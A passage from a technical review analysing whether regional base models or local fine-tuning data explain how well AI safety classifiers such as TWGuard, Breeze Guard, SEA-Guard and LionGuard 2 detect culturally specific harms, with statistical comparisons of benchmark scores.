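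With only 33 harmful prompts in a category, a few lucky or unlucky verdicts can change the score noticeably. If a classifier catches $TP$ of $P$ harmful prompts and raises $FP$ false alarms, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + P}$$

If neither model raised false alarms, Granite's score of 0.18 on scams means it caught about 3 of 33 prompts, and Breeze Guard's 0.93 means it caught about 29. The 95% confidence intervals for recall are roughly 3% to 24% for Granite and 73% to 95% for Breeze Guard. On financial advice, their scores of 0.38 and 0.80 mean they caught about 8 and 22 prompts, with intervals of 13% to 41% and 50% to 80%. The two models' intervals don't overlap in either category, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

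The other categories are less clear. If each also has about 33 harmless prompts and the two classifiers' errors are independent, the difference between two F1 scores in this range has a standard error of about 0.05. Breeze Guard's lead of 0.07 on medical misinformation could easily be noise. So could Granite's small lead on political manipulation, where its perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. On group hatred, Breeze Guard leads by 0.07 with reasoning and 0.12 without. The larger lead is about two and a half standard errors, which suggests a real difference, although it is the largest of eight comparisons in these four categories.

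The same caution applies to comparing Breeze Guard with and without reasoning. Hsu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with complex frauds because it raises the scam score from 0.85 to 0.93. That difference is about four prompts, and reasoning lowers the financial advice score by a similar amount.

### What Granite counts as harmful

Granite's failures on scams and financial advice need not come from missing knowledge. The harmful-content criteria that IBM lists as built into version 3.3 are general harm, social bias, jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour. Two more criteria cover how a chatbot responds. None is specific to scams, unlicensed investment advice or medical misinformation. Fraud could fall under general harm or under unethical behaviour, which IBM defines as actions that violate moral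 or legal standards, but both criteria leave a lot to interpretation.

In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe how annotators applied such criteria for the first version of the model. The 18 annotators they list all lived in the United States. The guidelines required them to mark a prompt unsafe if it fell into a listed category, or if it was unsafe by common sense and an AI model should not answer it. One example of unethical behaviour was a prompt asking how to steal money from a bank without getting caught. So the training covered financial crime, at least when the user asked for help with it.

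One scam prompt in TS-Bench, by contrast, is a message from "Shopee" that reports an unusual login and tells the buyer to verify their identity through a link. It doesn't ask the chatbot for anything. Someone who pastes it into a chat may want to know whether it is genuine, and the chatbot could safely reply that it looks like phishing. Hsu and colleagues label it harmful because their definition includes text that closely imitates fraudulent messages. Labeling it "safe" would be defensible under Granite's annotation rule.

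This explanation fits most of the scores. Granite does well on ethnic slurs and sexist insults, which are harmful under IBM's criteria even without a request, because the criteria for bias and profanity apply to the text itself. Medical misinformation fits less well, since Granite scores 0.80 on it without a built-in criterion. But Padhi and colleagues included misinformation among the four main topics of their synthetic harmful prompts.

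Lack of local knowledge also doesn't explain the fake Shopee message well. Phishing by impersonating an online shop is common worldwide, and a classifier doesn't need information about Taiwan to flag an urgent request to follow a link as suspicious. The cash-machine fraud depends more on local knowledge. Language could also matter, because IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English data. A model can have learned about phishing and still fail to apply its safety training to a message in Chinese.

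IBM's Granite accepts custom criteria, although IBM warns that users need to test them. Hsu and colleagues could have given Granite their written definition of a scam and tested it again on the same prompts. If the score had risen to 0.8, policy would explain most of the gap, but if it had stayed near 0.2, missing knowledge or poor transfer from English would be more likely. They used a standard template that told the model to consider cultural cues, but they do not report a run in which Granite was given the six definitions. Ollama, a service for running models locally, lists general harm as Granite's default criterion. MediaTek Research's sample code also instructs Breeze Guard to apply "general safety criteria" without defining them, but Breeze Guard, unlike Granite, had already learned the Taiwanese definitions from thousands of labelled examples.

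Breeze Guard's mistakes suggest that it relies partly on surface features. In early user tests, it sometimes flagged legitimate reminders to pay National Pension contributions, apparently because they resemble coercive requests for money. Its base model, Breeze 2, had continued pre-training on Taiwanese public documents and legal texts, which probably covered the pension scheme. Building a classifier on a local base model evidently does not guarantee that the classifier will use the base model's local knowledge.

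### The two test sentences

The two insults that Breeze 2 recognised and Granite missed before safety fine-tuning bear more directly on the question of knowledge, but neither sentence tested knowledge alone.

Hsu and colleagues report that Breeze 2 recognised "Hakka" as a high-risk term implying stinginess, but the Hakka sentence they tested has no control. A model that treated any mention of Hakka people as risky would also have flagged it, and a harmless sentence about Hakka food would have shown whether Breeze 2 was doing this. The published TS-Bench pair doesn't test this either. It includes the same Hakka insult, but the harmless sentence is about how people's spending habits differ and doesn't mention Hakka people, so a classifier could get both right by flagging the word "Hakka".

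The disability sentence requires less local knowledge than the Hakka one. The speaker claims that people with intellectual disabilities always drool, and hates being around people who drool. A model that has learned whom the Taiwanese term refers to can detect the contempt from the rest of the sentence. Granite described the sentence as a personal complaint, which may be because it had not learned the term or because it applied a lenient standard. Asking Granite what the term means, or which stereotypes Taiwanese people hold about the Hakka, would have tested its knowledge more directly.

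Despite these misreadings, the finished Granite classifier scored 0.86 on group hatred. Either Granite's knowledge has fewer gaps than the two sentences suggest, or most prompts in the category contain hostility plain enough to recognize without that knowledge.

### TWGuard, a local classifier on a global base

TWGuard is the strongest counterexample to the advice to start from a local model. Chu, Wang and Huang, who work at the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom, started from Llama Guard 3. They used public collections of about 25,000 conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and about 75,000 posts from the Gossiping board of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Two automated moderation tools selected prompts for human annotation, which produced only 48 harmful prompts from the chatbot conversations and 621 from PTT. To add more, they had a language model rewrite harmless chatbot prompts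 into harmful ones and kept the 633 that annotators judged harmful.

They tested each version on 665 prompts held out from the same pool:

| | Training examples | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, before local training | 0 | 0.843 | 0.564 | 0.026 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| TWGuard | 16,267 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Balanced set with rewritten prompts | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
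| Balanced set without rewritten prompts | 1,078 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

TWGuard caught 125 of the 133 harmful prompts, up from 75, while its false alarms fell from 14 to 1. Changing the threshold could not have done this, because that moves recall and false alarms in the same direction. The rise in AUPRC confirms that the classifier now ranks the prompts much better.

Fine-tuning on local labels greatly improved Llama Guard 3, a global model, with one pass over the data on a single processor. Either the base model already contained enough knowledge of Taiwanese harms for this test, or fine-tuning supplied what was missing. Both possibilities weaken the practical case for switching to a local base model, but only the second contradicts the strong claim that the base model must already contain this knowledge.

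### What TWGuard may have learned

One reason to doubt the second possibility is that the test closely resembles the training data. The harmful examples in both came from the same forum, chatbot and rewriting model, and the same team labelled them. If Chu and colleagues split the pool at random, about half of the harmful test prompts are machine rewrites. They made three candidate rewrites of each harmless prompt and do not mention keeping related versions on the same side of the split. Near-copies might have made the test easier for TWGuard, but they can't explain the whole gain, because the version trained without any rewrites caught 130 of the 133 harmful prompts.

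The harmless prompts are a more serious problem. Chu and colleagues took them from texts the moderation tools had scored as low in toxicity, and most of the harmful ones from texts the tools had selected for annotation. The two groups may therefore differ in tone, source and format as well as harmfulness, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell the groups apart.

The errors that Llama Guard 3 made before local training suggest one such shortcut. About 40 of its 58 misses (69%) used a question format common on PTT, in which the writer pretends to ask for gossip in order to insult or provoke. Learning only to flag this format would have raised recall from 0.56 to about 0.86. It might also have caused many false alarms, depending on how many harmless test prompts use the format, which the paper does not report.

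TWGuard learned more than that. Llama Guard 3 also missed about 18 harmful prompts in other formats. TWGuard missed only 8 in total, so it must have caught at least 10 of those 18.

It is also debatable whether learning the format is only a shortcut. Knowing that a gossip question on PTT is rarely sincere is local knowledge, and Chu and colleagues describe it that way. But Llama's pre-training data may have included PTT pages, so fine-tuning could have taught the model to pay attention to a convention it had already encountered, and the scores would be the same as if fine-tuning had taught it the convention itself.

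Only some of the published examples require local knowledge. In one, the writer asks how many more years it will take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. The malice is clear in any country, so Llama Guard 3 probably had the knowledge it needed but failed to treat an indirect wish as harmful. Another example uses a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien word for sex, written with Chinese characters that imitate its sound. Recognising it requires local vocabulary. TWGuard flagged the prompt, but Chu and colleagues do not report whether the word appeared in the training data. If it did, the model may have learned only to flag that word.

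The model also needed little data, which suggests that fine-tuning drew mostly on existing knowledge. Training on the smallest set, with only 1,078 examples, worked nearly as well as training on the full set. By the bound in the previous section, the labels in the smallest set carry at most 1,078 bits, while picking out 100 terms from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 1,136. The model could have learned more from the texts than from the labels, and a test with 133 harmful prompts may involve only a few unfamiliar terms. Still, a model that had to learn Taiwanese slang from scratch would probably have gained more from 15 times as much data. The larger set mainly cut false alarms, from 9 to 1, and recall was slightly lower.

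English results support the same conclusion. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to an English-language chatbot demo, TWGuard has an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3. Knowledge of Taiwan should help little there. Chu and colleagues suggest that both datasets contain informal wording, ambiguous intent and attempts to trick the model, which real users produce in any language. They also modelled their annotation process on ToxicChat's, so TWGuard may have learned a policy closer to that benchmark's. The size of the gain is uncertain because they took the 0.538 from the Qwen Team's report instead of running the model themselves, and F1 depends on the threshold. But at least part of what TWGuard learned seems to be general.

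Breeze Guard did worse than Granite on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.49 against 0.65 and an AUC of 0.84 against 0.94. This result can't be fairly contrasted with TWGuard, because there is no ToxicChat score for Breeze 2 before safety fine-tuning. Breeze Guard's lower scores could come from its narrow set of synthetic prompts, its base model or both.

Policy affects TWGuard's comparisons too. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard flagged 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to speak as President Tsai Ing-wen and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. Qwen3Guard evidently detected that the subject was sensitive, but it applied a stricter rule than the Taiwanese annotators did.

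A test on data from another source would help, but Chu and colleagues write that they could not run one because suitable data was scarce. MediaTek has since released TS-Bench, according to King of Computer Media's *MediaTek Innovation Center Launches Breeze 3 Series* (2026). Running TWGuard on TS-Bench's 400 prompts would show whether training on forum posts and chatbot conversations also helps with fake delivery alerts and illegal investment schemes. A high score would be hard to attribute to quirks in TWGuard's own data, but a low one could reflect either missing knowledge or a different policy.

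### Translated and culturally adapted data

Two other projects added multilingual data to general base models. For *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 386,661 examples in nine languages. They had a language model replace cultural references in English safety data before it was translated. In an Indian version, for example, a request for a joke about Jews became one about Sardars, a name for Sikh men.

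On the project's own multilingual test prompts, the untuned Llama model had an F1 of 77.6%, and the final classifier had 85.2%. Joshi and colleagues note that a general model may define harm differently from their guidelines, so some of this gain probably comes from learning those guidelines. An earlier safety classifier, built on the same Llama base but safety-trained only in English, scored 63.9%, below the untuned model. English fine-tuning had apparently made the model worse at judging prompts in other languages, presumably without erasing what it knew about them. A finished classifier's score can therefore understate its base model's knowledge, which is another reason for caution about Granite.

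Joshi and colleagues also measured the effect of cultural adaptation separately. A version trained on plain translations averaged 81.7% across their benchmarks, and adding adaptation raised the average to 82.8%. The largest gain, about four points, was on a general multilingual benchmark. On RTP-LX, which tests for culturally specific toxic language, the score fell by half a point. These results look more like the benefit of varied training data than of new cultural knowledge.

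However, CultureGuard is a weak test of whether fine-tuning can add local knowledge, because its data contains little that general models do not already know. A language model adapted the examples, and sometimes changed only superficial details or nothing at all. Joshi and colleagues then kept an adapted example only if the majority verdict of four other models matched the original label, so this filter would have removed an insult that most of those models failed to recognise. Chu and colleagues later tested the released model under the name NemoGuard. Although it was trained on 37,335 Mandarin examples, it scored below TWGuard on the Taiwanese prompts.

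In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to ten South Asian languages and English. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model with 4 billion parameters, largely on machine translations of CultureGuard's data. IndicGuard's average F1 is about 0.056 higher than CultureGuard's on the languages they share. But the test prompts come from the same translated collection as IndicGuard's training data, and Hindi was the only one of the ten South Asian languages in CultureGuard's training data. IndicGuard's training on these languages and translations could explain its lead.

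IndicGuard scored lowest on cultural prompts, with an average F1 of 0.852, against 0.867 for general harms and 0.923 for jailbreaks. Bramhecha and colleagues say that adding cultural training data improved performance, but the scores they give for this come from testing one final model on different sets of prompts, not from comparing models trained with and without that data.

They also tested six languages that were absent from the safety training, including Nepali, Konkani and Sanskrit. F1 on users' prompts ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Scores were slightly higher on cultural prompts than on general ones in four of the six languages, but cultural chatbot responses were harder to classify than general ones in all six. This is evidence that safety training transfers between related languages. It is not much evidence of knowledge about each community, because the cultural examples were translated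 from Hindi, and an insult translated into Konkani may not be one that Konkani speakers use.

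## Studies that change the base model and keep the safety training fixed

Breeze Guard and TWGuard differ in base model, training data and policy, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. A better design is to give several base models the same safety fine-tuning, with the same labels and policy, and run them on the same local test. Any difference in their scores beyond chance then comes from the base models.

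That difference need not be local knowledge, because base models also vary in size, general ability and fluency in the language of the test. A second test on general harms helps to separate these. Let $S(m,T)$ be the score of base model $m$ on test $T$ after the shared fine-tuning. The useful quantity is

$$\Delta = \big[S(\text{local}, T_{\text{local}}) - S(\text{global}, T_{\text{local}})\big] - \big[S(\text{local}, T_{\text{general}}) - S(\text{global}, T_{\text{general}})\big]$$

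A base model that is stronger overall does better on both tests, which leaves $\Delta$ near zero. A positive $\Delta$ suggests an advantage specific to local material, but that advantage could be fluency, since a model may process Malay well without having learned which Malay insults are in current use.

Both the strong and the weak claim predict a positive $\Delta$, so telling them apart also requires varying the fine-tuning data to see whether the gap persists. Few studies vary both the base model and the fine-tuning data, and most of those that vary the base model change several of its properties at once.

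### Regional and general base models in Southeast Asia

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) trained safety classifiers for Southeast Asia on far more local data than the Taiwanese teams had. A language model wrote guidelines for each combination of topic, country, prompt type and intended label. A 27-billion-parameter regional model then followed those guidelines to write prompts in the persona of a resident of a given age and sex, and four models wrote responses.

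A model reasoned about each text ten separate times, each time choosing a point on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). Texts with an average score below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest "sensitive". The team dropped texts whose label or country did not match the request, along with those that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently. This left about 870,000 examples in each of seven Southeast Asian languages.

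Two of the three classifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, start from regional SEA-LION models. The third starts from the general 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These are AUPRC scores on culturally sensitive prompts and responses from SEA-SafeguardBench, with two other families of classifier for comparison:

| Classifier | Base model | Prompts, English | Prompts, regional languages | Responses, regional languages |
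|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 4B | SEA-LION (regional) | 58.3 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| SEA-Guard 8B | SEA-LION (regional) | 61.2 | 59.0 | 71.3 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | Gemma 3 (general) | 59.7 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Gemma 2 (general) | 53.2 | 51.8 | 47.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 (general) | 52.2 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Gemma 2 (general) | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | Qwen (general) | 40.8 | 32.4 | 43.7 |
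| PolyGuard 8B | Qwen (general) | 53.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| PolyGuard 8B | Ministral (general) | 49.9 | 41.1 | 56.2 |

The classifier built on the general Gemma 3 model matches or beats the two built on regional SEA-LION models in the regional languages. This is only weak evidence against the advice to start from a regional model, because Gemma 3 is 1.5 times the size of the larger SEA-LION model and three times the size of the smaller one. The classifier built on the smaller SEA-LION model nearly matches the Gemma 3 classifier on prompts, so regional pre-training may have made up for the difference in size.

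Gemma 3 also had some local knowledge to begin with. Tasawong and colleagues chose all three models because they did well on SEA-HELM, which tests how well models understand the region's languages and cultures. A general model that does well on this test probably learned a lot about the region in its original pre-training.

A footnote in the paper comes closer to testing a base model that lacks something. The team also fine-tuned other models on 100,000 examples, including a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Llama 3 and a regional SEA-LION version of Llama, but only the three chosen models performed well. The footnote gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the gaps were or whether more data would have closed them. A larger version of the rejected Gemma succeeded and the SEA-LION Llama did not, so being a regional model was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

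Similarly, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026) in Qatar fine-tuned two general Gemma models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and a smaller bilingual encoder to build *FanarGuard*, a filter for Arabic and English. On a test of Arab cultural norms, the filter's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.79 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the human annotators differed from one another (0.80).

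A general base model may therefore be enough for judgements of this kind. But Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately prioritised norms over cultural facts. One of their examples is a chatbot that recommends frog meat, which conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. A global model's pre-training data very likely included those norms, so the model only needs to learn that this filter should apply them, which is mainly a matter of policy.

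### Classifier families that differ only in the base model

Versions of one classifier normally share their safety data, so comparing versions built on different base models approximates keeping the safety training fixed. PolyGuard is a multilingual classifier trained largely on translated examples. Its two 8-billion-parameter versions, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's Ministral, score 41.0 and 41.1 on cultural prompts in the regional languages. On English prompts and on responses, the Qwen version leads by about four to five points.

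The two versions score almost the same, which suggests that the translated training data, or its policy, limits both scores. It could also mean that the two base models lack the same knowledge, since neither was built for the region. The SEA-Guard classifiers, which use local training data, score about 20 points higher, but they also have different base models and a different policy.

ShieldGemma, Google's family of classifiers, varies the size of the base model instead. Its score on cultural prompts in the regional languages rises from 51.8 at 2 billion parameters to 55.7 at 9 billion and 59.4 at 27 billion. Although Google designed it mainly for English, the largest version scores slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter SEA-Guard on these prompts, but 13 points lower on responses.

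Larger models are better at most things, so the general prompts in the same benchmark are a useful control. From 9 to 27 billion parameters, ShieldGemma gains 6.5 points on cultural prompts in English and 3.7 on those in the regional languages. On general prompts, it gains 1.0 in English and loses 0.3 in the regional languages. The improvement is concentrated in the cultural prompts, as we would expect if the larger base model had learned more facts about the region. But part of it could come from better reasoning about ambiguous requests, and the general scores were already above 80, so they had less room to rise.

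Qwen3Guard does not show the same pattern. Its 4-billion-parameter version scores 49.0 on the regional cultural prompts, and its 8-billion-parameter version scores 47.6. Doubling the size of the base model evidently doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use any extra knowledge the larger model has.

### Why millions of local examples leave scores near 60

SEA-Guard was trained on six million synthetic examples, hundreds of times as many as either Taiwanese team used. If fine-tuning readily added local knowledge, one might expect SEA-Guard to score higher than about 60 on cultural prompts. The base models may lack the knowledge, but the labels or the test could also explain the score.

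The team hired 32 native speakers to check 100 examples each. The speakers judged 79.5% of the examples to be high quality and another 12.3% to have the right safety label but awkward writing. The remaining 8.2% had poor writing and poor labels. Most of these were in Burmese, where the generated text sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English.

An error rate of 8% sounds like a serious limit, but its effect depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a text $x$ has a true probability $\eta(x)$ of being harmful, and a fraction $\rho$ of all labels are flipped at random. The probability that the label reads "harmful" is then

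$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,\eta(x)$$

For any $\rho$ below one half, this increases with $\eta(x)$, so a classifier that learned the noisy labels perfectly would still rank texts correctly. AUPRC depends only on the ranking, so random errors should do little damage with hundreds of thousands of examples per language.

Systematic errors are worse because adding more data from the same labelling model only repeats them. If that model has no knowledge of a certain insult, it will label the insult safe every time. These errors would cluster in texts that require local knowledge. SEA-Guard's ceiling may therefore partly reflect gaps in the labelling model's knowledge rather than limits on what SEA-Guard's base models could learn.

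The experiment with smaller training sets fits either explanation. Performance did not rise steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 examples per language, though it improved at a million. Tasawong and colleagues suggest diminishing returns and accumulating noise as the causes. The weak claim predicts slow improvement, but a fixed set of labelling errors could also produce it.

Policy also makes the task harder. The benchmark includes a category of "sensitive" prompts, which are neither clearly safe nor overtly harmful, and every classifier the team examined handled them badly. Where to draw the line between safe and harmful in this category depends on the user's tolerance as well as on facts. One example in the paper is a prompt based on the assumption that all Indonesians are Muslim. A classifier needs a little local knowledge to recognise that this is false, but it also needs a rule for whether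 a chatbot should refuse the request.

In preliminary experiments, adding general safety examples to the fine-tuning data improved scores on general tests but lowered them on cultural ones. The extra examples probably moved the decision boundary towards general harms rather than erasing many facts about Southeast Asia. If so, a low cultural score can reflect the balance of the fine-tuning data even when the base model has the relevant knowledge.

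### Five base models with the same hate-speech training

Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *SGHateCheck*, ran a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned five models on the same labelled posts in English, Mandarin and Malay, then tested them on short statements about groups in Singapore. Four of the models have about 7 billion parameters: Mistral and LLaMA2 are general, and SeaLLM and SEA-LION are regional. The fifth, mBERT, is an older and much smaller multilingual model. These are their F1 scores, including those on held-out posts from two of the training datasets, the English HateXplain and the Chinese COLD:

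| Base model | Singapore tests | HateXplain | COLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (general) | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| SeaLLM (regional) | 0.593 | 0.657 | 0.749 |
| LLaMA2 (general) | 0.493 | 0.728 | 0.719 |
| mBERT (general) | 0.390 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| SEA-LION (regional) | 0.257 | 0.192 | 0.378 |

Regional models came second and last, so the ranking doesn't clearly show whether a regional base model helps. SEA-LION's failure on the Singapore tests is weak evidence about its local knowledge, because it also failed on held-out posts from the dataset it was trained on. It either learned the task badly or was a weak model to begin with. mBERT had the best scores on the held-out posts but the second-worst on the Singapore tests, so its success on familiar kinds of text did not transfer.

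The most useful comparison is between SeaLLM and LLaMA2. Ng and colleagues describe SeaLLM as a model with the LLaMA2 architecture, pre-trained in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. It scores 0.100 higher than LLaMA2 on the Singapore tests but 0.071 lower on HateXplain, an American English dataset. With HateXplain as the general test, $\Delta$ is 0.17. A generally stronger model would not score higher on the Singapore tests and lower on HateXplain, so regional training probably helped.

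SeaLLM's pre-training may have helped mainly with language. In Malay, SeaLLM caught 91% of hateful statements and LLaMA2 caught 58%, with similar false positive rates of 46% and 43%. Tamil was not among SeaLLM's listed pre-training languages or in the fine-tuning data, and there SeaLLM caught 0.5% of hateful statements and LLaMA2 caught none. SEA-LION's pre-training did include Tamil, and it also caught none, but it failed nearly everywhere else too.

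The tests also measure understanding of language more than knowledge of culture. Ng and colleagues built them from templates such as "[group] are a pest", most of them translated from an English test, and filled in groups that matter in Singapore. A model that understands the sentence and recognises the group can detect the hostility without knowing any local stereotype. The slur category requires more local vocabulary, but its scores appear to rest on only about ten statements per language. SeaLLM scored higher than LLaMA2 on Malay slurs (0.78 to 0.56) but lower on Singlish and Mandarin slurs. With so few cases, mixed results like these would be expected by chance.

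### A readout on frozen representations

LionGuard 2 (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the Singapore government's moderation classifier, comes close to the pure readout case. Its developers used a fixed embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network on those numbers. The network has 0.85 million parameters and trains in under two minutes on ordinary processors. Since the embedding model never changes, the classifier can use only distinctions that the embeddings already encode.

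The team trained the same small network on six embedding models in turn. On RabakBench, a test of Singaporean text, F1 for Singlish ranged from 44.6 with an embedding by Snowflake to 88.1 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The other four scored between 51.9 and 64.2. (One of them, a small Qwen model, shares three of its four RabakBench scores exactly with a Cohere model, so its row may contain a copying error.)

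The 43-point spread with the same labels and classifier shows how much can depend on the base representation, but it does not show that local knowledge is the cause. OpenAI's embedding has 3,072 numbers per text and most of the others have 1,024, so it gives the small network more input features. Measuring F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 may also penalise embeddings that tend to produce low scores.

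Translation ability seems a poor explanation for the differences in scores. The Snowflake model placed English sentences closer to their Malay, Tamil and Chinese translations than the other five models did, yet it had the worst Singlish score. OpenAI's model placed English and Tamil sentences the furthest apart but had the best Tamil score.

With the best embedding frozen, the choice of training data also made a large difference. Classifiers trained on comments from Singaporean forums had an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for those trained on public English datasets and 81.5% for those trained on both. Because the embedding was the same each time, the local labels improved the classifier by 35 points without adding any knowledge to the embedding. This is the clearest case for the boundary view. A developer who had tried only the English data might have wrongly concluded that the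 embedding lacked knowledge of Singapore.

The result is limited by its English datasets, which contained material such as posts from a suicide forum and titles of adult videos and so differ from Singaporean comments in genre as well as country. The average shows that most of the test required no new knowledge, given a sufficiently good embedding, but it does not measure performance on rare terms that the embedding may not encode.

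In one case, letting the representation change seems to have helped a lot. In an earlier pilot, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the weak Snowflake model on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, and it reached a Singlish F1 of 67.3, compared with 44.6 when frozen. OpenAI's frozen embedding reached 85.8 with the pilot data, so fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the two models. The comparison is rough because the frozen Snowflake score comes from the later training set.

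Llama Guard 3, a global safety classifier, gained even more from LoRA training on the pilot data. Its score on the same Singlish test rose from 55.2 to 89.8, slightly above that of the frozen OpenAI embedding. Some of this gain reflects Singapore's own harm categories, but the classifier did not need a Singaporean base model to reach this score.

### Nigerian tweets and the value of local pre-training

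Llama Guard and a commercial embedding differ in almost every respect. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, compares two models that are more alike. Both are versions of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, so they share an architecture and a tokenizer. One is XLM-T, an existing model made by continuing XLM-R's pre-training on tweets from around the world. Tonneau and colleagues made the other by continuing XLM-R's pre-training on 198 million Nigerian tweets, which matched the amount of text used for XLM-T.

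The team then fine-tuned both on the same set of about 4,000 labelled Nigerian tweets. They also fine-tuned XLM-T on three other datasets, which separates the effect of the labels from that of pre-training. The scores are average precision, a close relative of AUPRC, on a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets:

| Further pre-training | Fine-tuning data | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 198 million worldwide tweets | American posts | 0.6% |
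| 198 million worldwide tweets | Nigerian tweets on protests and an election | 1.9% |
| 198 million worldwide tweets | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
| 198 million worldwide tweets | The team's broad Nigerian set | 22.5% |
| 198 million Nigerian tweets | The team's broad Nigerian set | 33.1% |
| 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | The team's broad Nigerian set | 33.7% |

Only 0.16% of the tweets were hateful, so random guessing would score 0.16%. Fine-tuning on American posts barely improved on that, and narrow local labels helped very little. Broad local labels raised the score to 22.5%, and local pre-training added another 10.6 points, a smaller gain than the labels gave.

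The advantage from local pre-training is probably real, although the sample has only 49 hateful tweets, so a few lucky rankings could change these figures. The 95% intervals for the two matched models, 18.8% to 26.2% and 28.8% to 37.4%, don't overlap. On a second set of nearly 2,000 tweets, about half of them hateful, local pre-training raised average precision from 84.5% to 90.2%.

It is less certain what the model learns from pre-training on Nigerian tweets, because they contain Nigerian English, Pidgin, Hausa and Yoruba as well as facts about Nigerian society, and pre-training teaches all of these together. Increasing the pre-training data elevenfold, to 2.2 billion tweets, made almost no difference, even though the model may have seen the test texts without their labels. The larger set appears to be the whole collection from which the test tweets came.

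BERTweet, a model pre-trained from scratch on English tweets, did as well as the Nigerian model without targeted training on Nigerian text. Tonneau and colleagues point out that most Nigerian tweets are in English, that BERTweet's vocabulary suits social media, and that its training data may include some Nigerian tweets. Another version of XLM-R, further trained on Nigerian Pidgin news, scored only 19.1%. The style of the training text seems to have mattered at least as much as the country it came from.

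One comparison bears directly on the weak claim. The team found about 40% of its fine-tuning examples by searching for keywords linked to hate, and the rest by a method that produced more varied examples. The Nigerian model significantly outperformed BERTweet when both were fine-tuned only on the tweets from the keyword search, but the two tied when fine-tuned on the full set. Local pre-training helped more when the labelled examples were less varied, and more varied examples could substitute for some of it. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the strong claim in which fine-tuning data can never make up for what the base model lacks.

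In one small example, fine-tuning also corrected a local error. A common Hausa greeting contains a string of letters that is an antisemitic slur in American English. The same base model, XLM-T, gave tweets with the greeting very high hate scores after fine-tuning on American posts, but not after fine-tuning on Nigerian ones. The model may have learned the greeting's meaning from the Nigerian posts, or it may just not have learned from them that the string was a slur.

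### Changing the text that a model reads before moderation training

In a study at Spotify, *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models*, Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to add local knowledge. They started ten models from the same BERT weights and trained each to summarise up to 50,000 recent news articles from one country. They then trained the models to write moderators' reasons for removing podcast content. Finally, they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on top of it to detect violations. The data for the last two stages contained 2,822 violating and 4,393 acceptable podcast excerpts.

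All ten copies outperformed a baseline BERT on podcasts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The model with American news did best on American podcasts, with an AUC of 0.948, and the one with British news did best on British podcasts, with 0.880. But the American model beat the Canadian one on Canadian podcasts, 0.891 to 0.839, and the British and Australian models were statistically tied on Australian podcasts.

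The gain over the baseline is weak evidence for local knowledge. Even models trained on news from distant countries beat the baseline, which, as described, also lacked the training on moderators' reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest that additional, more recent text may explain the improvement. BERT's original training data was old, and some of the violations concerned recent topics such as COVID-19.

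Comparing the ten copies with one another avoids these problems but has another flaw. The team trained each copy on moderators' reasons from its own country before training every copy on all the moderators' reasons. The American model was therefore trained on both American news and American safety examples, which outnumbered those from any other country. Its advantage on American content could come from either the news or the safety examples.

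The best-controlled experiments pre-train models from scratch. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the pre-training text at a time. In one series, they used an automatic toxicity score to remove toxic documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way on three datasets of toxic language. Architecture, size, tokenizer and labels were identical.

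The strictest filter left 61% of the text and lowered the models' average AUC for detecting toxicity by 5.2%, relative to the unfiltered model. The loss was very uneven:

| Test | Unfiltered text | Strictest toxicity filter | Least toxic text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 | 90.0 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | 85.7 |

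The drop evidently depended more on what text was removed than on how much. When the team used a quality filter that removed 54% of the same collection, toxicity detection improved by 1.8%.

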